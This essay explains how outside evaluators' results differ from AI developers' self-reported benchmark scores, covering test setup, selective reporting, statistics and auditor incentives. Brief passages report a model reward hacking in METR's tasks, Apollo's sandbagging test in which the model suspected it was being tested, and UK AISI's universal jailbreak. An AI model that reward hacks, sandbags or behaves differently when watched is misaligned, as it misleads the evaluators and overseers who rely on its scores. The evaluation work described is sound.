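# How independent outside evaluation changes the reported results of AI systems

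## What counts as an outside evaluation and as a reported result

Companies that develop AI systems test them before release and publish the results, usually in a launch announcement or an accompanying technical document. Other organisations sometimes test the same systems or review the company's evidence, and their conclusions do not always match the company's. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 and reported that it scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created and runs FrontierMath, published its own result for o3, which had by then been released to the public. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch's figure was closer to 10%.

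Epoch's 10% may be a correction of the earlier 25%, but both the model and the set of problems had changed in the four months between them, so both numbers could also be accurate measurements of somewhat different things. How the 10% should change a reader's view of the 25% depends on what each side ran, under what conditions, and how free Epoch was to publish its findings.

A reported result is a score, finding or risk judgement that a developer publishes about its own system. OpenAI's 25% is a score. A statement that a model could not meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon is a risk judgement, which usually rests on many scores and a good deal of argument. Reported results can change without any outside involvement. OpenAI published its page on a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of it. The page gave Fable 5.1, a rival model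 from Anthropic, a score of 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. A spokesperson said that OpenAI always verifies its evaluations before publication and that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. This explains changes to the draft that journalists had received, but not changes to the live page.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

An outside evaluator is anyone other than the developer who tests a system or reviews the developer's evidence about it. The developer's own staff conduct first-party evaluations, contractors working for the developer conduct second-party evaluations, and organizations independent of the developer conduct third-party evaluations.

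Several kinds of organisation work as outside evaluators. Governments run evaluation institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members, including Australia, Kenya and the European Union, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Non-profits such as METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, test models before and after release. Benchmark owners such as Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation write the tests and keep the answers. Academic groups also evaluate models, often without special access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Commercial testers include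 the security firm Irregular and, since Anthropic made it a partner in 2026, the consultancy Accenture. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate a further kind of evaluator, "independent verification organisations", though Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the law doesn't require developers to use one.

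Third-party evaluations vary in how independent they are, depending on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who supplies access to the model and who decides on publication. FrontierMath is independent in some of these respects but not in others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who had commissioned them.

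Other evaluations are independent in some respects but not others. xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI conducted 16 runs on FrontierMath itself and Epoch graded the answers, so only the grading was third-party. When outsiders test OpenAI's models before release, OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, as it explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

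In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. The paper's leading example, a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, shows how an evaluator can shape the content of a test and still depend on others for the result. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The researchers found no record of Kenya running a model, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

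How much an outside evaluator can examine is separate from how independent the evaluator is. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for the depth of an evaluation. At the lower levels, an auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and regard levels three and four as not yet feasible.

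### What goes into a score

A model's percentage score on a benchmark depends on both the model and the test procedure, and at least six parts of the procedure can change it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents the settings for the benchmark before its June 2026 revision, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows the effect of a second attempt.

| Ingredient | What it covers | Example from FrontierMath |
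|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and its reasoning setting | OpenAI tested a prerelease o3, Epoch the public one |
| Harness | The software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, retries, context management | The model can reason at length and run Python code, for up to 30 seconds a call |
| Budget | Tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time or money | One million tokens a problem, ten times the allowance before November 2025 |
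| Task set | Which problems count | 290 private problems in the main set, 48 in the hardest tier |
| Scoring rule | What earns credit | One point for a correct answer, none for a wrong or missing one |
| Number of attempts | How many tries the model gets | GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the hardest tier in each of two runs, and 17% if a success in either run counts |

Routine technical problems can also affect a reported result. When Grok 4 was tested on the hardest tier, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts. Epoch's rule for that run was to send such problems straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong, so the resulting score of 2% partly reflected connection failures. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems of the same tier, one in the automatic grader and one in the problem's wording, and adjusted the scores of the affected models. In the June 2026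 revision, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

The right settings also depend on the claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates tests of what a model can do at its best from tests that compare models and tests of how well safeguards hold. A test of a model's best performance should use the strongest harness available, while a comparison of two models should generally use the same conditions for both, even though the shared harness may suit one of them poorly. A developer and an outsider can therefore run the same benchmark competently and still publish different numbers.

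Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give, by improving the prompts, adding tools or raising the budget. Too little elicitation, called under-elicitation, produces a score below what the model can do. When UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated hacking exercise, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the highest budget tested. A score taken at 10 million tokens would have been accurate for that budget but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Elicitation can also make a score too high, if evaluators tune the set-up so closely to the test items that the score no longer carries over to new ones.

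Contamination means that test questions or answers have reached the model, through its training data or a web search during the test. The score then reflects memory or retrieval instead of skill. This was an obvious concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI had access to solutions. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch held back the other 20, which allow a rough check. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but eight problems are too few to prove much.

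METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent is likely to complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both estimates were based on the same model behaviour and differed only in whether reward hacking counted as success.

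The last term is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. A benchmark contains a limited number of problems, and another set of equal difficulty would have given a slightly different score by luck. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). For Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, Epoch reports 38% with a standard error of 3 points on the 290 problems of the main set, and 19% with a standard error of 6 points on the 48 problems of the hardest tier. The formula reproduces both standard errors. For o3, it gives about 3 points for a score of 25% on the 180 problems that OpenAI used and about 2 points for 10% on Epoch's 290. The 15-point gap between those scores is about four times their combined standard error, so luck in the draw of problems is a poor explanation for it. This calculation does not show which of the other ingredients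 was responsible.

### What an outside evaluation can do to a reported result

An outside evaluation can confirm the reported result, change the number, change what the number means, add a finding the developer did not have, or change a decision. One evaluation may do several of these.

Outside evaluations usually confirm a result only under certain conditions. The GPT-6 Astra page listed a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, after an advance draft had given 98.6%. OpenAI noted that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, had independently measured 99.9%. But Fortune reported that the Foundation used a particularly powerful set-up around the model, so the agreement may not extend to a plainer one. In other cases the number changes, as it did for o3 on FrontierMath.

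An outside evaluation can also change what a result means without changing the number. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it understood that high scores might block its deployment. The model kept answering correctly, scoring 100% on both versions of one test. Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than it looks, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it does not.

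UK AISI's experts added a finding about the same model. They discovered a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the safeguards for all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They strengthened the attack by using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried the pattern from one turn of the conversation to the next. Outsiders have a lasting advantage in finding flaws because developers cannot find every serious one themselves, particularly once people use a system in settings the developer never considered. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for flaw reporting in general.

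It is hardest for outsiders to establish that an evaluation changed a developer's decisions. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also credits testing by CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems. Both accounts come from the developer, which is usually the only party that knows what it would have done without the evaluation.

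In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's existing assessment. They may rerun the tests (replication), examine whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure (methodology review), or review the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion (holistic review). In robustness work, they use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

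These functions describe why a developer brings in an outsider, and the five effects describe what then happens to the published result. The functions and effects do not match one to one. A confirmatory assessment can refute the original result. The Forum notes that replication often finds errors in the original testing or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and either can change the number. Methodology review tends to change what the result means instead, for example by showing that a test of dangerous biological knowledge measures ordinary microbiology. It cannot catch faults that appear only when someone runs the test. Robustness work and supplementation are more likely to produce new findings. None of the three functions guarantees a changed decision, because the developer or a regulator decides what to do.

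The Forum's scheme also assumes that developers invite assessors, at the times and depths they judge useful. Epoch tested o3 after its release without needing an invitation. When developers do commission a replication, the Forum reports that assessors more often rerun selected results than a whole suite, choosing those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. How often these replications overturn a result is therefore weak evidence about the many results that nobody reran.

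## Why a reported score can be too high or too low, and what a second score tells us

A developer and an outside evaluator can publish different scores for the same system for five reasons, and the gap between the scores is the sum of the five effects:

*developer's score − outsider's score = selective reporting + difference in setup + difference in model version + difference in task sample + chance*

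Every combination of setup, model version and task set has a long-run success rate, which is the average score over a very large number of runs. To explain the gap between a developer's score and an outsider's, we can start with the rate for the developer's combination and switch first to the outsider's setup, then to their model version, then to their tasks. The drop in the rate at each step is the effect of that difference. The effect of selective reporting is the average amount by which picking a favourable result shifts the developer's score. Chance accounts for the rest of the difference between each score and its own long-run rate. The size of each drop can depend on the order of the steps, because a harness may help one model version more than another, so we can't always assign every point of a gap to a single cause.

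### How large the parts can be

Test setup alone can change a score substantially. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests check the model's repairs. On another benchmark, tau-bench, the model developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness and tasks under six resource limits, and success rates rose as the limits loosened.

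Many of these problems lower the outsider's score in particular. Outsiders often reach open models through commercial hosting services, and Epoch AI found services that cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests. The services handled a newer model noticeably worse than an established one, and outsiders most want to test new models quickly. An evaluator who counts these failures as wrong answers will publish a lower score than the developer did, even if the developer reported its score honestly.

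Even small differences in the task sample can matter. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solves 70% of those 477 problems would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed all 23 missing ones, and 71.4% if it solved them all.

To measure how much scores vary by chance, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times on all 500 problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation within a configuration ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores still varied when the model's deliberate randomness was set to zero. Small numerical differences in the computing remained, and two runs on the same problem often diverged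 within the first few percent of their text and reached different solutions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this range holds for similar tasks, models and conditions, and that evaluators need to estimate the spread in their own tests.

If a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two honestly reported runs has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points. About one pair in twenty would differ by more than 5.5 points even with the same setup, model and tasks, so a gap alone doesn't show dishonesty.

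Two scores can agree without being accurate. Contamination can raise both, and a faulty grading program can distort both if both evaluators use it. A lucky run can also raise the developer's score by about as much as a better harness raises the outsider's. The two scores may not be fully independent, either. Epoch AI describes outsiders trying to reproduce known scores to check whether their connection to a model works. If an evaluator looks for bugs only until the scores match, the agreement is partly a result of the decision to stop there.

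Small tests also limit what agreement between two scores can show. Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were close to its own results. But GPQA-Diamond, one version of the test, has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. A developer's score for one model could easily be inflated by 2 points and still appear to match.

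### Reporting the best of several runs

Selective reporting can inflate a score even when every run is conducted honestly. Suppose a developer tests a model ten times and publishes only the best score. If the scores are normally distributed around the model's long-run average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.1 points, too high. An outsider who repeats the test once under the same conditions will on average get a score about 3.1 points lower than the published one.

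| Runs made | Average inflation from reporting the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The inflation grows slowly because a new run raises the best score only if it beats all the earlier ones. One configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 22.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The calculation predicts a best run about 2.8 points above that average, and the actual best run, at 25.2%, was 2.9 points above it. The researchers published the average, but a developer who had kept only the best run could have reported 25.2% without altering any data.

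Picking the best attempt on each problem raises a score much more than picking the best whole run. Another model in the same experiment solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single attempt, and 52.9% when a problem counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. The higher figure is a legitimate measure for a user who can retry and recognise a correct answer, but it misleads a reader who takes it for a single-attempt score.

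Developers also choose among prompts, and the differences in score between prompts are partly real and partly luck. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied the choice of prompt in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or group them by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. The main public benchmark, MTEB, uses one instruction per task, which the developer may supply. The researchers tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible instructions per dataset, and compared the resulting scores with the reported ones.

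Most of the models' reported scores were above their median scores with the alternative instructions. On two sentence-similarity datasets, every model scored higher with the default instruction than with any of the more than 40 alternatives. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve selection, is that a model works best with the instruction it was trained on. The pattern therefore shows that reported scores overstate what a user would get with another reasonable prompt, but not how much of the excess came from selection.

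Some reported scores were too low. Three models of the BGE family did badly at classifying the sentiment of tweets, where their default instruction was to represent the sentence for searching passages. Almost any instruction about classification produced better results. The error persisted on a public benchmark even though nobody gains from such an error.

The effect on rankings is less clear. The main text of the study reports that one model rises from fifth to third place if it is tested with its best prompts and the others with their defaults. The appendix repeats the calculation on resampled tasks and prompts, and there the same model's average rank improves only from 4.05 to 3.90. Any of the six models could reach or approach first place if it were tested with its best prompts and its rivals with their worst. That would require one party to choose the prompts for every model, as a developer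 can when it runs its competitors' models for a comparison table.

### When a low score suits the developer

In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, a high score can delay a release or require the developer to add safeguards. The developer then has a reason to report its lowest run instead of its highest, and the lowest of ten runs would be about 3.1 points too low on average. A developer can also get a low score without hiding any runs, by stopping early when improving the test setup.

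Most faults in a test setup, such as a cut-off answer or a missing tool, lower the score. Developers who want a high score have a reason to find and fix these faults, but those for whom a low score is convenient have less reason to spend time and money looking for them. Under-elicitation can therefore result from neglect by people who would never falsify a result.

If an outsider's score is higher than the developer's, the model has shown an ability that the developer missed, provided that the successes are genuine and not reward hacking. If the outsider's score is equally low, both may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. An outsider with less time, computing power and knowledge of the model than the developer is likely to miss some of that ability, so its agreement adds little reassurance.

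Developers don't always have an incentive to get a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer that sells its model to security companies may want to advertise a high hacking score, and one that fears a disaster or a lawsuit has reason to find out the most its model can do. The reader therefore needs to consider which result would have suited the developer in each case.

### How much an endorsement is worth

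Outsiders often give a verdict instead of a number, for example that a developer's safety claim is sound. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how far such a verdict should move a reader's belief. Suppose that 80% of developers' claims are accurate and that an evaluator endorses 95% of the accurate ones. If it also endorses 90% of the inaccurate ones, the probability that an endorsed claim is accurate is

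(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%.

An endorsement raises the reader's probability that the claim is accurate from 80% to 81%. If the evaluator endorses only 20% of inaccurate claims, the second term in the denominator falls from 0.18 to 0.04, and the endorsement raises the probability to 95% instead.

| Evaluator | Share of all claims endorsed | Accurate, given endorsement | Accurate, given refusal |
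|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses 90% of inaccurate claims | 94% | 81% | 67% |
| Endorses 20% of inaccurate claims | 80% | 95% | 20% |

Both evaluators treat accurate claims the same way, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat inaccurate ones. Readers can seldom observe that treatment directly. They can count how often an evaluator endorses claims, but an endorsement rate of 94% could come from a lax evaluator or from an excellent one in a field where nearly every claim is true. To tell the two apart, someone has to recheck a sample of the endorsed claims.

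An evaluator may endorse inaccurate claims because it lacks the skill or access to detect the errors. It may also have reasons to overlook them, which economists have studied mostly in accounting, credit rating and pollution control.

### Evaluators whom the examined party chooses and pays

Companies usually hire their own auditors, so a company that wants a favourable report can look for an auditor likely to give one. This practice is called auditor shopping. An auditor with a reputation for leniency then attracts clients, and a strict auditor loses business, even if nobody asks anyone to lie.

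*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a market in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors and factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. For most factories, this was less than the cost of the required work, which included three visits a year and laboratory analysis of the samples, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

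Shopping can distort published results even when every evaluator is honest. If two honest evaluators test a system, each with a chance error of 2 points, and the developer publishes the higher score, that score will be 1.1 points too high on average, as in the best-of-two row above. The developer gains more from shopping when the evaluations are noisier.

Pressure can also distort the evaluator's own judgement. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, MIT Sloan Management Review) argues that bias usually enters when auditors form their judgement, before they decide what to report. Auditors know the client's staff and would feel the loss of the contract at once, while the investors who might suffer are strangers and the harm to them is distant. Accounting standards are often vague enough to justify the convenient answer. Threats of punishment will do little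 to correct the bias if auditors sincerely believe that answer.

Their evidence comes largely from experiments in which participants read the case file from a road accident lawsuit and predicted the judge's award. Participants assigned to the plaintiff's side predicted much higher awards than those assigned to the defendant's side. Paying them for accuracy had no measurable effect. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that it works by changing how people interpret the evidence.

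Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult cases with no clear answer under the rules. Those who read that the company in the case had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who read that an outside investor had hired them. The effect is modest and the cases were hypothetical, but the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put the participants on their guard.

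In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and then privately estimated its value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a fixed fee and others earned more if their side did well, but the form of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates. The advisers knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much.

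These results suggest that a flat fee won't make an evaluator impartial if it still feels it is working for the developer. They don't support the stronger claim that impartiality is impossible while such ties exist. Duflo and colleagues regarded their experiment as a test of that claim, and auditors reported more truthfully when the experiment changed how they were assigned, paid and checked. Risk judgements are more exposed to this kind of bias than benchmark scores, because vague questions leave more room for it than automatic grading does.

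### When inflating a result pays

Economists reason that deliberately inflating a result pays when the gain exceeds the chance of a check times the penalty. If an inflated score brings $10 million in extra sales and outsiders check one score in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter the developer, assuming every check exposes the inflation.

Noisy tests make this assumption unrealistic. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and a developer reports the best of ten. An outsider who makes one run and treats only gaps above 5.5 points as suspicious will catch this developer about one time in seven, so the necessary penalty rises to about $1.4 billion. If developers must instead publish the average of ten runs, and the outsider also averages ten, honest averages will rarely differ by more than 1.8 points. A developer who passes off its best run as an average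 will exceed that limit more than 80% of the time, and the necessary penalty falls to about $240 million. A rule about how to report scores can therefore deter misreporting as much as a large increase in the number of checks.

A developer can also avoid a check by withholding the result. The theory of voluntary disclosure begins with an argument that this shouldn't work. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers assume that a silent developer has an average score. Every developer who scores above 50 then gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the process continues until only the worst stay silent and customers can treat silence as a sign of a low score.

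This argument holds only if publishing a result costs little and customers know that the developer has one, can verify it if it is published, and notice when it is missing. These conditions often fail for AI systems. Readers of a launch announcement rarely know which other tests the developer ran, and a missing outside evaluation may mean only that the evaluator lacked time or access.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this failure among agencies that rate investments for the issuers who sell them. In the model, an issuer sees its rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Sophisticated investors treat a missing rating as a bad one, while trusting investors keep the opinion they already had. The more trusting investors there are, the less an issuer loses by not publishing a bad rating. The paper also cites work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole,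 in which sellers who can hide a failure may try a strict certifier first and then move to an easier one.

### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

The main argument for paid evaluators is that self-interest should keep them honest. An agency caught endorsing bad products loses the trust that makes its endorsements worth buying.

The model by Bolton and colleagues supports this argument under a specific condition. An agency receives a signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and the signal is right with probability *e*. Good and bad investments are initially equally common, and only bad ones can default, with probability *d*. An investment the agency believes is bad therefore defaults with probability *e* × *d*. If the agency rated it as good and it defaults, investors discover the lie and the agency loses its future profits, *R*. The agency therefore inflates the rating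 when its fee exceeds *e* × *d* × *R* and tells the truth when the fee is lower, which is the same deterrence condition as before except that a default exposes the lie instead of a check.

In the same model, reputation is not always enough to prevent inflated ratings. Agencies inflate more in boom times, when defaults are rare and more investors take ratings at face value. They also favour large and repeat clients, who bring in more fees. Competition can make matters worse because an issuer can get two ratings and choose to publish only the better one, although investors would learn more from seeing both. Under a broad range of assumptions, the total gain to investors, issuers and agencies combined is smaller with two agencies than with a monopoly. In a related model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, which Bolton and colleagues discuss, an agency may build a reputation through accurate ratings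 and then exploit it by issuing inflated ones.

The model may overstate how well reputation keeps agencies honest, because it assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption somewhat extreme. For AI evaluations, it is most plausible for scores on public benchmarks, because anyone with access to the AI system can run the test again. A judgement that a system can't help someone build a weapon may never be tested this way. If no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the evaluator was right or only lucky, so a careless evaluator can keep its good reputation for a long time.

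Bolton and colleagues consider two reforms to the ratings market. The first is to have issuers pay the agency in advance, whatever the rating, so that the agency no longer gains from inflating it. Issuers could still shop for a favorable rating, so the second reform requires publication of every rating an issuer requests. Epoch's terms for testing Grok 4 come close to this combination, since xAI provided funding and the result would be published whatever it was. Bolton and colleagues also warn that an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so someone may also need to oversee its methods.

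## Comparisons of developers' and outsiders' results across many systems

A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's score for one model can have many causes. But if developers as a group inflate their results, their scores should usually be higher when the two differ, and a comparison across many models could show this.

### Published and independent scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own results for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, that experts with PhDs answer 65% of the questions correctly and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web. Epoch chose one model per developer, the best performer among those it had tested. It took the published scores mostly from release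 papers, blog posts and model documentation.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
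| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

For each model Epoch ran a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error:

*z = (published score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error*

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. By convention, a gap is significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which requires a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96. The largest *z* in the table is 1.0. Epoch concluded that the published scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare. It also looked for signs of majority voting, in which a model answers each question several times and submits its most common answer, and found none.

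Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so for the last row Epoch used a figure from another outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. That row is therefore not a test of a developer's claim, and it has the only sizeable negative gap. Without it, the average gap is +1.1 points rather than +0.7, and six of the seven remaining gaps are positive.

If the seven errors are independent, the standard error of the average gap is about 1.0 point (the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by seven). The average gap is therefore 1.1 standard errors from zero, and one at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Six or more of the seven gaps would fall on the same side by chance about one time in eight. The seven results suggest slight overstatement but are too few and too noisy to establish it.

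### What the comparison could have missed

A developer could have inflated its score by several points without failing Epoch's test. A published score had to exceed Epoch's by 3.9 points for Grok 4, and by 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, to be significantly too high. Anthropic could have claimed 79% for Opus 4.1 and still passed. The test has an 80% chance of flagging a score inflated by about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.6 to 9.0 points depending on the model.

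Pooling the seven models makes the test more sensitive. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. This rules out an average inflation of 5 points in these published scores, but an inflation of 2 or 3 points remains possible.

The standard errors themselves need a closer look, because the developers and Epoch used the same questions. Epoch follows the method of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. A score then contains two kinds of luck. The draw may happen to include many questions that suit the model, and the model may happen to answer well on the day. Miller separates them as follows:

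*variance of the score = (V + A/K) / n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. *V* is the variation between questions in the model's long-run chance of success, and *A* is the average variation in its answers to the same question. Increasing *K* reduces only the second term. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, so nearly all the uncertainty left in those scores comes from which questions were sampled.

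That uncertainty matters to a reader who wants to know how a model would do on new questions. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Miller works, the method is meant to produce conclusions that would hold for a new test with equally difficult questions. But if the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond happen to suit GPT-5, they raise OpenAI's and Epoch's scores alike, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain a gap between the two scores.

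Miller's formula for two sets of results on the same questions takes this into account:

*variance of the gap = variance of the first score + variance of the second − 2C/n*

*C* is the covariance between the two sets of success rates, which measures how far the same questions are easy in both. Only some of the questions that are easy for one model are easy for another. In an invented example in Miller's paper, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on a test of 5,000 mathematics problems, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the gap between them a standard error of about 1.0 points, while a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results reduces it to 0.7. When both scores come from the same model in the same setup, *C* equals *V*, so the error from the choice of questions disappears and only random variation in the answers remains.

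Epoch's z-test includes variation from the choice of questions, which makes it too lenient. It also omits random variation in the developer's own runs, which makes it too strict, but this second error is usually smaller.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much luck remains. Each answer is right or wrong, so the total variance per question is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.131 for GPT-5's success rate of 84.5%. Epoch's standard error of 2.2 points corresponds to a variance of only 0.096 per question, because averaging over repeated runs has removed most of the luck. Assuming Epoch's usual 16 runs, a single run of GPT-5 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The same calculation gives about 1.4 points for Grok 4, 1.8 for Qwen 3 and 1.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. The method doesn't work for the other three self-reported scores, where Epoch's standard errors are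 about as large as a single run would produce.

The average gap for these four models is 1.2 points. If each developer ran the test once, the standard error of that average is about 0.8 points, so chance could explain the gap. If each developer averaged 16 runs, the standard error is only about 0.3 points, and the gap is four times that size. Chance would then be a poor explanation, and the cause would have to be a difference in setup or model version, or selective reporting. Epoch's comparison doesn't record how many runs the developers made, so the data are consistent with either explanation.

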